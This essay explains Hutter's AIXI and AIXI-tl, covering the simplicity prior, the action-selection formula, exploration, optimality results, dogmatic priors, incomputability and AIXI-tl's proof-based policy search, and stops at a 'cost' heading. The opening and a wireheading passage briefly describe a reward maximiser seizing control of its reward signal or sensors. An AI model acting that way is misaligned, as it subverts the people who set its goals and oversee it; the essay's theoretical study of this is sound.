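# AIXI and AIXI-tl: what they search for, and whether they want anything in the world

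## Agents, rewards and the preference for short programs

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs, gives more weight to shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It is the best-known formal account of a supremely capable agent. Its formula has symbols for actions, inputs, the reward number that comes with each input, and programs, but none for anything in the outside world, such as the position of a chess piece or the temperature of a room. Some researchers conclude that AIXI wants nothing in the world. Others argue that maximising the reward number would give it strong reasons to seize control of whatever produces that number, and a third group doubts that it could represent itself as part of the world.

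The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and described it fully in the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). AIXI combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, with the theory of sequential decisions that John von Neumann and Richard Bellman had begun. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

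### The loop of action and percept

The theory divides everything into an agent and an environment, which exchange symbols in numbered steps. At each step the agent outputs an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation (a camera image, say) and a reward, which is a real number. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. In the 2000 paper, Hutter drew the agent and environment as two machines joined by two tapes, one carrying actions to the environment and the other carrying percepts back to the agent. Each machine also has a working tape that the other cannot read.

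Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a person who takes either an umbrella or sunglasses each morning, and then sees whether the day is sunny or wet. If we convert the slide's losses into rewards between 0 and 1, the umbrella earns 0.9 in sunshine and 0.7 in rain, while the sunglasses earn 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain. Expected reward is the sum of the possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability. With a 30 per cent chance of rain, the umbrella has an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, and the sunglasses have 0.7. The umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain exceeds one in eight, even when the day will probably be dry.

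An umbrella does not change tomorrow's weather, so the walker can treat each morning separately. In most tasks, though, an action can affect later rewards. In chess the agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move, and an agent that looked only at its next reward would find almost all moves equally good. Hutter's agent therefore adds up rewards over many steps, up to a horizon, the last step whose reward it counts. Some versions of the theory gradually give later rewards less weight instead of cutting them off. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) does this with a discount function, and a fixed horizon is the special case where the discount reaches zero.

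The definition doesn't specify where the reward comes from. In 2000, Hutter justified including one by saying that people would eventually be the system's environment and would want to "dictate what is good and what is wrong". In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he imagined a humanoid robot whose reward combined its battery level and the condition of its body with marks from a teacher. Whatever its source, the reward reaches the agent as a number in its percept.

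### Worlds as programs

Our walker took the chance of rain from a forecast, but an agent in an unknown environment has no forecast to use. AIXI instead treats every environment that a computer could simulate as a hypothesis.

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a finite table of rules. Some Turing machines only add numbers or only sort lists. A universal Turing machine can do the work of any of them. It takes a description of another machine, followed by that machine's input, and reproduces what the other machine would have done. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, calls the universal Turing machine the standard abstract model of a general-purpose computer.

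If a definite procedure computes each percept from the actions taken so far, then some Turing machine carries out that procedure, and a universal machine will do the same when given that machine's description as a string of bits. Such a string is an environment program, which takes the agent's actions and outputs percepts. It could describe a chess opponent, a street with its weather, or a whole physical universe with people in it, provided that a computation could reproduce it. Environments can also involve chance. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) explains, for the case of pure prediction, that the string may encode a machine and then continue with further bits, which the machine can use as ordinary input or as coin tosses. A noisy world then amounts to a collection of deterministic programs, one for each way the tosses could fall.

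Including the real world among AIXI's hypotheses assumes that a computer could reproduce its physics. Hutter's book holds that modern physics strongly supports this assumption, at least for the aspects of the world that matter. Genewein and colleagues call it widely accepted but disputed, and mention Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may involve physics that no computer could reproduce. If Penrose were right, the true environment would be missing from AIXI's hypotheses, and the theorems that assume its presence would not apply.

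### Solomonoff's prior

Any finite history fits infinitely many programs, so the agent needs to rank them before the evidence comes in. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates this with a watch that shows one o'clock. It may be one o'clock, or it may be three and the watch is two hours slow, or it may be ten in the morning and a friend has moved the hands forward as a joke. All these hypotheses fit what the owner sees, but an owner who gave them equal credence could not use the watch to tell the time.

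Solomonoff's rule gives a program of *n* bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, which is the probability of producing that program by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1 in 1,024, and a 20-bit program about 1 in a million. The rule gives every hypothesis some weight, following a principle usually credited to Epicurus, and gives simpler ones more, as Occam's razor recommends. We can call this the simplicity prior, since the weights that hypotheses carry before any evidence are usually called a "prior".

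Evidence then eliminates programs. In an invented example, a computer has only four programs, none of which needs any actions as input, and the bits 0, 1, 0 arrive one at a time. The percentages are each program's share of the remaining weight.

| Output of the program | Length | Weight | Share at the start | Share after 0, 1 | Share after 0, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000000… | 3 bits | 1/8 | 60% | out | out |
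| 0101010… | 4 bits | 1/16 | 30% | 76% | 94% |
| 0111111… | 6 bits | 1/64 | 8% | 19% | out |
| 0101011… (ones from then on) | 8 bits | 1/256 | 2% | 5% | 6% |

The first 0 doesn't change the shares, because all four programs predicted it. The 1 removes the program that prints only zeros, which had the largest share, and the next 0 removes the third program. The two remaining programs give the same predictions for the next three bits, so their shares stay the same. Their predictions differ on the seventh bit, and the agent expects a 0 with a probability of 16/17, or 94 per cent. If a 1 comes instead, only the long program remains, and it has all the weight.

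Eliminating programs never changes the relative weights of two that survive. The shorter one began with sixteen times the weight of the longer one, and it keeps that advantage until a bit contradicts one of them. So the prior still matters after a great deal of evidence if the evidence fits both programs. Hutter's slides give a similar example, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Most people continue it with 5, but the rule *i*⁴ − 10*i*³ + 35*i*² − 49*i* + 24 also gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, and then 29. Both continuations fit the terms seen so far, so only the length of the rule counts against 29.

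With the full, infinite set of programs, the prior probability of a bit string *x* is

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*),

where the sum runs over the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*. (It counts each program only up to the last bit that the machine has read by the time it finishes printing *x*, which prevents double counting.) The probability that the next bit is 1 is *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*), the weight of the programs that print *x* and then a 1, divided by the weight of those that print *x* at all. This is the calculation in the table, carried out over all programs. It is also the step that no computer can complete, since no general method tells us which programs will eventually print *x* and which will run forever without doing so.

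The scheme learns quickly in terms of data, though not computing time. Suppose that a program of *n* bits generates the sequence. The mixture of programs always gives the whole true sequence a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, the weight of that program. Each time the mixture gives some probability to a wrong next bit, its probability for the true sequence shrinks by at least that fraction, so the total error is limited. The bound in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* implies that the probabilities given to wrong bits, added up over an infinite sequence, come to at most *n* × ln 2, or about 0.69*n*. For a world with a 1,000-bit program, the total is less than 700.

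AIXI applies the same weights to environment programs, which read the agent's actions and print percepts. It discards a program if, given the actions the agent took, the program would have printed a different percept from the one that arrived. The AIXI formula then averages future reward over the remaining programs. Adding actions creates a complication, because the history may contain very little evidence about actions the agent hasn't tried. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but in general not the value of actions it never takes.

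### Why the choice of machine matters

The length of a program depends on the language we write it in, and each universal Turing machine amounts to a different language. Suppose that on another machine the alternating program in the table needs 12 bits, while the program that switches to ones still needs 8. After the same evidence, the odds reverse, and the agent gives a probability of 94 per cent that the seventh bit is 1.

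The choice of universal machine has a limited effect on a program's weight. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter of some fixed length, say *c* bits. Moving to a new machine therefore lengthens the shortest program for a given output by at most *c* bits and lowers that program's weight by a factor of at most 2ᶜ. In pure prediction, a different machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, however long the sequence runs. That number can be large, though. A 100-bit interpreter can shift a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰, and an agent with little data would be fully exposed to that shift.

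Leike and Hutter proved that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI, and one of their constructions shows why. They pick an arbitrary computable policy and then a universal machine that gives a very high weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from it. Unlike a predictor, which sees the next bit whatever it guessed, an agent sees only the results of its own actions. While AIXI follows the policy, every percept fits this environment as well as it fits the normal mixture, so the environment never loses weight. AIXI then keeps to the policy unless the future reward it expects from doing so is already close to zero. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites it as a notable example of a prior under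 which AIXI does not converge to acting optimally.

These machines are contrived, and nobody would choose one by accident. But Leike and Hutter also point out that attempts to identify a natural universal machine have been inconclusive, so there is no agreed standard for excluding the bad ones. Strictly speaking, "AIXI" therefore names a family of agents, one for each choice of universal machine and horizon. A general claim about what AIXI would do has to be true of every agent in the family, or the writer has to specify which one it concerns.

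### What "goal" can mean

Hutter argues in his book that we can describe nearly everything we call intelligence as pursuing a goal or, more broadly, maximizing some utility function. A few lines later he gives survival and spreading as the goal of animals and humans. "Goal" has shifted from meaning a quantity to meaning a condition of the world. In ordinary speech it often also implies a felt wish, and much of the disagreement over AIXI depends on distinguishing these three meanings.

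In the simplest sense, a goal is a number to be maximised. For the walker in the earlier example, that number is the daily score, and for AIXI it is the sum of its rewards up to the horizon. In reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising such a sum. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider this too narrow for a general theory of agents, because standard AIXI covers only agents that maximise an external reward signal. They extend the definition of AIXI so that the agent can assign a utility to any history. This covers a much wider class of agents, but the utility still depends on a record of what the agent did and received.

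A goal can also be a world-directed utility function, which scores states of the world itself. For the walker, this would rank dry coats above wet ones, whatever score anybody wrote down. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a chess agent whose utility is 1 for states in which it has won and −1 for states in which it has lost. The same paper describes a reward maximiser that does best in any state where its reward signal is stuck at 1, regardless of the board. Getting reward by taking over the signal or the sensors instead of doing the task is usually called wireheading. The two agents might play identical chess for years and still have different goals.

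Real-world volition here means having a goal about states of the external world and acting to bring them about. Maximizing a sum of rewards does not by definition amount to this. It might still lead an agent to change the world a great deal if doing so raised the sum, but that possibility needs a separate argument.

Finally, a goal can be a felt desire, such as the walker's dislike of being wet. The formalism does not address whether AIXI or anything like it could feel a desire, which is a question about consciousness. Hutter wrote in 2012 that he did not know whether anything rigorous could be said about consciousness, and he left the subject to philosophers of mind. Real-world volition, as defined above, does not depend on feeling, because an agent could score states of the world and act on the scores whether or not it felt anything.

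## How AIXI chooses an action

Suppose that AIXI has reached step *k* and has to choose its next action. It has a history of actions and percepts behind it, and a number of steps left before the horizon, *m*. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the whole rule for this choice in one line:

*aₖ* = arg max(*aₖ*) Σ(*oₖrₖ*) … max(*aₘ*) Σ(*oₘrₘ*) [*rₖ* + … + *rₘ*] × Σ(*q* : *U*(*q*, *a₁*…*aₘ*) = *o₁r₁*…*oₘrₘ*) 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*))

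Here *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards. *U* is the universal Turing machine, *q* is an environment program, and *ℓ*(*q*) is the program's length in bits. The parentheses after each "max" and each Σ show what it ranges over. "Max" means the largest value, and "arg max" means the action that produces it. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

### From the programs outwards

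The sum on the far right is for one complete sequence of actions and percepts, from step 1 to step *m*. The sequence matches the real history up to the present, then continues with one of many possible futures. The sum adds the simplicity-prior weights of all environment programs that would print exactly these percepts in response to these actions. A future therefore gets a large total if several short programs would produce it, and zero if no program would.

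Every sequence begins with the real history, so programs inconsistent with it drop out of all the sums. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes this elimination as the way AIXI learns, and the formula contains no other learning mechanism.

The square brackets contain the sum of the rewards from now until the horizon. Past rewards don't appear, because the next action cannot change them. Multiplying this sum by the total weight of the programs gives the contribution of this sequence.

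The alternating maxima and sums then combine the contributions, beginning at the last step. For each possible last action, the formula adds up the contributions over all possible last percepts, and it keeps the action with the highest total. This gives a value to every situation the agent might be in just before step *m*. The formula then uses those values to repeat the operation at step *m* − 1, and so on back to the present. Chess programs evaluate positions in a similar way, but they assume the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, whereas AIXI takes a weighted average over percepts.

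The maxima and sums have to alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses the next action. If all the maxima came first, the formula would select a fixed sequence of actions that ignored everything the agent saw along the way.

The agent's search consists of weighing programs and action sequences. It happens inside the agent, before it acts, and has no effect on the environment. Trying an action in the world to see what happens is separate from this search, and AIXI does it only if the search selects that action.

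### A choice between two programs

In an invented example, only two programs fit the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits long. The agent can go left or right, and one step remains.

| | First program (3 bits) | Second program (5 bits) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/32 | |
| Belief | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Reward for left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right | 0.4 | 1 | 0.52 |

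The first program has four times the weight of the second, which gives beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2. Left has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40, and right has 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. AIXI goes right, even though the more probable program pays more for left. (The formula uses the raw weights and so compares 0.0625 with 0.08125. Dividing both by the total weight turns them into 0.40 and 0.52 and cannot change which is larger.)

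Suppose the agent gets another turn, and the percept after its first move contained a reward of 0.4. The second program would have printed a 1, so this percept rules it out, and AIXI assigns all its belief to the first program. Left is now worth 0.5 and right 0.4, so AIXI goes left. It has applied the same rule as before to a smaller set of programs.

An agent that knew from the start that it had two turns could take this correction into account. Going right twice, whatever happens, has an expected reward of 1.04. Going right once and then choosing the better action for the surviving program has an expected reward of 0.52 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.12. The formula gives 1.12 because its second maximum comes after its first sum.

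These calculations don't specify what the rewards stand for. The 0.5 could be a teacher's mark or a number that somebody typed in for no reason. The first program could contain a simulated street with people in it, or a table with two entries. If its length and output were the same in both cases, AIXI would make the same choice, because the formula uses nothing else about a program. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to each, also leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that the environment never stops producing percepts.

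### When AIXI tries something new

Designers of learning agents often have to decide how much an agent should experiment, weighing the chance of finding better options against the time wasted on bad ones. The AIXI formula has no term for curiosity, but the action it selects is sometimes an experiment.

We can see this by changing the rewards in the example. Left now gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs, while right gives 0.4 under the first and 0.8 under the second. The agent's beliefs in the two programs are still 0.8 and 0.2. It can learn which program is true only by going right, since both predict the same percept after left. With one step remaining, left is better, with an expected reward of 0.50 against 0.48 for right. With two steps remaining, going right first gives up the same 0.02 but raises the expected reward of the second step from 0.50 to 0.56. AIXI therefore goes right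 first, for an expected total of 1.04 rather than the 1.00 it would get by going left twice.

The information has value here only because the agent can use it to collect more reward. Genewein and colleagues contrast this with methods that give an agent extra reward for novelty or unpredictable observations. Such a method could keep an agent watching static on a screen, because static is always new even though it is useless. AIXI would have no reason to watch it, and it stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

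"Certain enough" depends on the prior and the horizon. Suppose the second program is ten bits longer than the first, so its share of the belief is 1 in 1,025. Trying right lowers the expected reward of the current step by almost 0.1 and raises that of each later step by only about 0.0003. The experiment is worthwhile if at least 341 further steps remain after it. With fewer, AIXI goes left until the end. Going left never tests the second program, so its share of the belief never changes. If the second program is the true one, the agent gets 0.3 less reward at every step than it could have and never finds out. By its own standard it has made no mistake, because given its beliefs, the experiment would have lowered its expected total reward.

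Hutter had conjectured that AIXI's actions would eventually be optimal on average in any computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. As Lattimore and Hutter explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the key step was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The result covers every agent that starts with a fixed prior and maximises expected reward in computable environments, so a better choice of universal machine wouldn't help.

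Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey with experiments, lists agents that seek information for its own sake, agents that add bursts of exploration, and agents that use Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random and acting for a while as if it were true. All of these replace AIXI's rule with another, and the extra exploration can sacrifice reward. Leike and Hutter discuss Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which does become optimal on average, but only by taking actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. They also doubt that this kind of optimality is worth having. It compares the agent with the best that anyone could still achieve from its present position, so an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap from which nothing better is possible.

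A stricter standard requires the agent's expected reward to approach the best achievable value and stay there. Lattimore and Hutter proved that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can come within 0.25 of the best value in the long run in every computable environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that can come arbitrarily close. The agent predicts its future reward directly, without a model of the environment, and at every step has a small fixed probability of choosing an action at random. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true pattern of its rewards, a demanding condition because that pattern depends on the agent's own behavior.

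### What the optimality theorems assume

Hutter (2003) wrote in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that there were strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". By 2009 he was more cautious, writing that a convincing notion of optimality was still lacking. Several theorems do hold, but they differ a good deal in what they assume and how much they rule out.

Bayes-optimality follows directly from AIXI's definition. If we average each possible agent's expected reward over all the environment programs, weighted by the prior, no agent scores higher than AIXI. This result requires no assumptions about the real environment, but it doesn't guarantee how well AIXI will perform there. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every individual environment. Shane Legg and Hutter later proposed the same weighted average as a measure of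 intelligence, so AIXI has the maximum score on that measure by construction.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves that AIXI has this property, assuming only that every environment has positive weight. A policy that did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in one would have a higher weighted average across environments, but AIXI already has the highest.

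Hutter also proved a "balanced" version, which limits how much a rival can gain in one environment by losing in another. In the first version of the two-program example, with one step remaining, an agent that went left would gain 0.1 over AIXI if the first program were true and lose 1 if the second were true. The weights alone determine what fraction of the loss the gain can reach. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so the theorem caps the gain at a quarter of the loss, or 0.25.

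Thirteen years later, Leike and Hutter showed that ordinary Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish between policies here, because every policy has it, including one that always does nothing. Suppose a rival policy seemed to beat the do-nothing policy in every environment. At some point the rival must do something for the first time. Some computable environment replays the percepts up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does nothing and 0 forever to an agent that does anything else. The rival loses in that environment, so it doesn't beat the do-nothing policy everywhere. We can construct a similar environment to favor any other policy.

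The third result is more substantive and concerns self-optimising policies. Hutter calls a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its average reward per step approaches that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start, as the horizon grows. He proved that if some policy is self-optimising for a class, then so is the policy that maximises expected reward over a weighted mixture of that class.

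The condition holds when the agent can recover from its mistakes. In a Markov decision process, the next observation depends only on the last observation and the last action. Hutter calls such a process ergodic if some policy would visit every state infinitely often. An agent in an ergodic process can therefore act at random at first, estimate how the environment behaves, and then exploit what it has learned. Hutter's sketch of a proof uses roughly *m*^(2/3) random steps out of *m*. For a million steps that is about 10,000, or 1 per cent, and the share shrinks as the horizon grows. If the agent discounts later rewards, the theorem needs a discount that makes it look further and further ahead as it ages. The common geometric discount, which multiplies the weight by the same factor at each step, does not qualify.

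The class of all computable environments doesn't meet the condition. It includes a world where going left at the first step brings a reward of 1 forever and going right brings 0 forever, and another where these rewards are reversed. The agent must take that step before it receives any percept, so no policy can do well in both worlds. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to AIXI, whose hypotheses include both. It also doesn't show that AIXI would be self-optimising in an ergodic process, because it concerns an agent whose hypotheses are all ergodic processes, and AIXI also considers worlds where one wrong step is fatal.

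### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses a specially chosen universal machine to give extra weight to an environment where any departure from some policy brings a reward of 0 forever.

The new machine gives weight ½ to the punishing environment and weight *ε*/2 to the ordinary mixture of environments (the "normal world"), where *ε* is a small number we choose. With *ε* = 0.01, the punishing environment has a probability of about 99 per cent, and this stays the same as long as the agent follows the policy. Suppose the policy is "do nothing", and that it earns an average of 0.02 per step in the normal world, out of a possible 1. If the agent departs from the policy, it has a 99 per cent chance of getting 0. Even if the normal world then gave it the maximum reward forever, the expected value of departing would be just under 0.01. This is less than the 0.02 it gets for doing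 nothing, so AIXI does nothing. In general, AIXI follows the policy whenever the policy's expected value is above *ε*.

The machine that produces this behaviour is fairly close to an ordinary one. For *ε* = 0.01, Leike and Hutter's bound implies that any program written for the ordinary machine needs at most seven extra bits to run on this one. Translating programs in the other direction requires a description of the policy, which is short if the policy is simple. We therefore can't exclude dogmatic machines just by requiring that ordinary programs stay short on them.

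Leike and Hutter give examples of what can go wrong with a dogmatic prior. In a task where the agent receives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. In a Markov decision process, it can keep AIXI in any loop that yields a small reward. For any policy and any finite horizon, some universal machine makes that policy the only optimal one up to the horizon. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof by pairing each environment with a punishing counterpart that has a much higher weight. This extends the construction to classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture.

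The AIXI that does nothing is still Bayes-optimal, because it maximises expected reward under its own prior, but this optimality now depends entirely on the choice of prior. If we measure its intelligence with a different universal machine, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. For any computable policy, there is also a machine that puts the policy's score arbitrarily close to the highest possible. AIXI is still Pareto optimal too, but so is every other policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

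The theorem shows that bad machines exist, not that AIXI with an ordinary machine would behave foolishly. Leike and Hutter suggest using their examples of bad machines to help identify unnatural ones. An agent that counts only its next reward is immune, because it ignores the later rewards that the punishing environment would take away. But Hutter originally claimed that AIXI is the most intelligent *unbiased* agent, and that requires a neutral choice of prior, which nobody has found.

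### Why no computer can run it

The calculation is enormous even before counting the programs. With two possible actions, two possible percepts and a horizon of 100 steps, there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible futures, or about 10⁶⁰. But that number is finite, so a large enough computer could in principle go through them all.

The sum over programs is a different kind of obstacle because no method can determine whether an arbitrary program will halt, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) notes. We could run all the programs side by side and add each one's weight when it finishes printing the required percepts. The running total would rise towards the true value, but we'd never know how much weight the unfinished programs would still add.

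This shows that the obvious way of computing AIXI fails. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that every other way fails too, for any universal machine. If some program computed AIXI's actions, we could write an environment that runs a copy of that program alongside the agent. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the copy does, and a reward of 1 forever after the first difference. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight, *w*, in AIXI's prior. AIXI always does what its copy does, so it receives 0 at every step. It learns to predict the results of its own policy, so the reward it expects falls towards zero. But no percept contradicts the environment, so AIXI's belief in it never falls below *w*, and the expected reward for doing something different is always at least *w*. At some step, the expected reward for carrying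 on must drop below *w*. AIXI should then do something different, but by assumption it does the same as its copy, so the program cannot exist.

Some incomputable quantities are still limit computable, which means a procedure can produce a series of answers that approach the correct one, though nobody can tell how close any given answer is. Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit computable in 2009, and again in 2012, when he called AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". But Leike and Hutter found that the standard version with an infinite horizon is not limit computable.

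They trace the problem to two causes. The first is ties, because when two actions have exactly the same value, successive estimates may never show whether the difference is zero or just very small. We can avoid this by accepting any action whose value is within some small distance of the best.

The second cause is the way Hutter's definition treats environments that end. His formula counts only sequences of percepts that continue to the horizon, so a program that stops printing before then contributes nothing, even if it has already produced rewards. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent with two possible first actions. One brings a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other brings a tiny reward, after which the environment continues forever but gives no further reward. Under the standard infinite-horizon definition, the agent chooses the tiny reward. The definition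 therefore leads it to prefer environments that continue, even when no reward depends on their continuing.

Leike and Hutter therefore recommend a different definition of value, which counts every reward the agent receives whether or not the environment continues. With that change and a small tolerance for error, an infinite-horizon AIXI becomes limit computable. A computer could then produce a provisional action at any time and improve it with further calculation, but could never confirm that the current answer was good enough.

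## AIXI-tl and the approximations that have been run

AIXI's choice can remain uncomputable even if a small error is allowed. Leike and Hutter constructed priors for which choosing a nearly optimal action over a finite horizon is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. A computable agent therefore has to leave out part of what AIXI considers. Hutter's computable version, AIXI-tl, excludes every action whose value it cannot back with a proof, and it is still far too slow for anything beyond toy problems. The agents that researchers have run on real computers instead exclude most of AIXI's hypotheses.

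From here on, "cycle" means one round of action and percept, so that "step" can mean a step of computation.

### How AIXI-tl works

The letters *t* and *l* stand for limits on computing time per cycle and program length. Hutter considered the obvious way to apply them, which is to keep the AIXI formula but drop every environment program that is longer than *l* bits or takes more than *t* steps, and called the result practically useless. Such an agent still has to work through every possible future, so its performance guarantee only compares it with other agents that plan by brute force. A brute-force chess player with a reasonable amount of time plays very poorly.

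Hutter therefore designed AIXI-tl to search for policies instead. These are programs that read the history and output an action. They can use any method, including shortcuts that avoid most of the brute-force calculation, and they can keep notes from one cycle to the next.

The agent then needs a way to compare policy programs, but their true expected reward is as hard to compute as AIXI itself. Hutter therefore has each program output a rating along with its action. The rating is supposed to underestimate the program's expected reward from now until the horizon. Since any program could print an enormous number, AIXI-tl accepts a program only if there is a proof that its rating never exceeds its expected reward, at any cycle and after any history. Hutter calls this property "valid approximation".

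The whole algorithm runs as follows:

1. Write down every string of *l_P* bits, where *l_P* is a third limit, on the length of proofs. Check whether each string is a proof, in some chosen system of formal logic, that a particular program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard any program longer than *l* bits.
3. At each cycle, give every remaining program the latest action and percept, and run it for at most *t* steps. If a program does not finish in time, set its rating to 0 and its action to anything.
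4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating.
5. Receive the next percept and return to point 3.

The program in control can change at every cycle, so each program has to read the actions AIXI-tl took, which may differ from the ones that program would have chosen.

In the earlier example, with two environment programs of 3 and 5 bits and one cycle left, going left was worth 0.0625 and going right 0.08125 under the raw weights. A policy program could get a provable rating by running the environment programs one after another and adding up the weighted rewards. If rewards are never negative, the running total can only rise towards the true value, so the program can stop at any point and use the total as a rating that doesn't overstate the value.

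Suppose *t* is only long enough to run the 3-bit environment program. A policy program that goes left then has a rating of 1/8 × 0.5 = 0.0625, and one that goes right has a rating of 1/8 × 0.4 = 0.05. AIXI-tl goes left, although AIXI would go right. With a larger *t*, the policy program that goes right could run both environment programs and raise its rating to 0.08125, and AIXI-tl would make the same choice as AIXI.

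### Two kinds of search

AIXI and AIXI-tl both go through huge sets of programs, but AIXI's programs are hypotheses about the environment, while AIXI-tl's are candidates for controlling the agent.

| | AIXI | AIXI-tl |
|---|---|---|
| What it searches through | Environment programs | Policy programs |
| Effect of a program's length | Each extra bit halves its weight | None, up to the limit of *l* bits |
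| How the programs determine the action | A weighted average over all that fit the history | The highest rating wins |
| Effect of an unexpected percept | Eliminates programs that predicted something else | Changes the ratings, but eliminates nothing |

Hutter compares the two methods to a weighted majority and a "best vote", a distinction he had already drawn in his 2000 report. AIXI-tl selects policies without regard to their simplicity. In the example, the policy program that goes left would win even if it were 40 bits long and its rival only 20.

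AIXI-tl still favours simple hypotheses about the environment, but only through its definition of expected reward. This is the average reward over all environment programs that fit the history, weighted by the simplicity prior. The proofs must show that a policy's rating does not exceed this average. A policy that would do well only in a complicated world cannot have a high provable rating, because that world has a tiny weight in the average.

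### What the theorem guarantees

By Hutter's theorem, AIXI-tl's rating is at least as high as that of any eligible program, at every cycle and after every history. A program is eligible if it is at most *l* bits long, takes at most *t* steps per cycle, and has a proof of at most *l_P* bits that it never overrates itself. The theorem follows almost immediately from the construction, since every eligible program is among the candidates and AIXI-tl takes the highest rating.

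Hutter concluded that if any Turing machine can outperform human intelligence, AIXI-tl will too, within the same time up to a very large constant factor. This depends on the machine being able to justify its outputs, a limitation he acknowledged. A program might play superb chess without any short proof about its expected reward. It would then have to rate itself 0, and it would lose to a mediocre program with a provable rating of 0.01. Hutter doubted that a program could make good decisions beyond a certain level of complexity without some process of justification, but he granted that this justification might not translate into an estimate of expected reward within a reasonable time. Some programs may also never overrate themselves but have no proof of this, or only a proof longer than *l_P*.

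The theorem is also about ratings, which are not the same as reward received. Suppose that a program has a plan with a rating of 0.9, but in the next cycle it can prove only 0.1 for the rest of the plan. Another program with a rating of 0.2 then takes over and abandons the plan halfway. Hutter raised a related worry about chess, where it is hard to continue a game that somebody else has begun. He expected little trouble when a task divides into separate episodes, because control can then change hands between games. (In 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, challenged AIXI-tl with tasks involving copies of itself, which raise the separate problem of how an agent represents itself.)

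Hutter expected AIXI-tl's behaviour to approach AIXI's, "in some sense", as all three limits grow. He reasoned that a program can estimate the best achievable value from below, stop after any number of steps, and still have a provable rating. With enough steps, the rating comes as close to the best value as we like.

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this can fail. It uses a universal machine that makes every policy program also search, in the background, for a contradiction in the formal system AIXI-tl uses for its proofs. If the search ever succeeds, the program outputs a rating of 2, although the expected reward can be at most 1. If the system is consistent, the search never succeeds and does no harm. But a proof that a program's ratings are never too high would now also prove that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem,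 a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. No program passes the test, so AIXI-tl has nothing to run, however high we set the limits.

This machine is as contrived as the one behind the dogmatic prior, and AIXI-tl might do well on an ordinary machine. But the thesis still calls AIXI-tl "needlessly complicated" and describes its formal system as another point of failure. It recommends a simpler approximation that does converge to AIXI.

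### The cost

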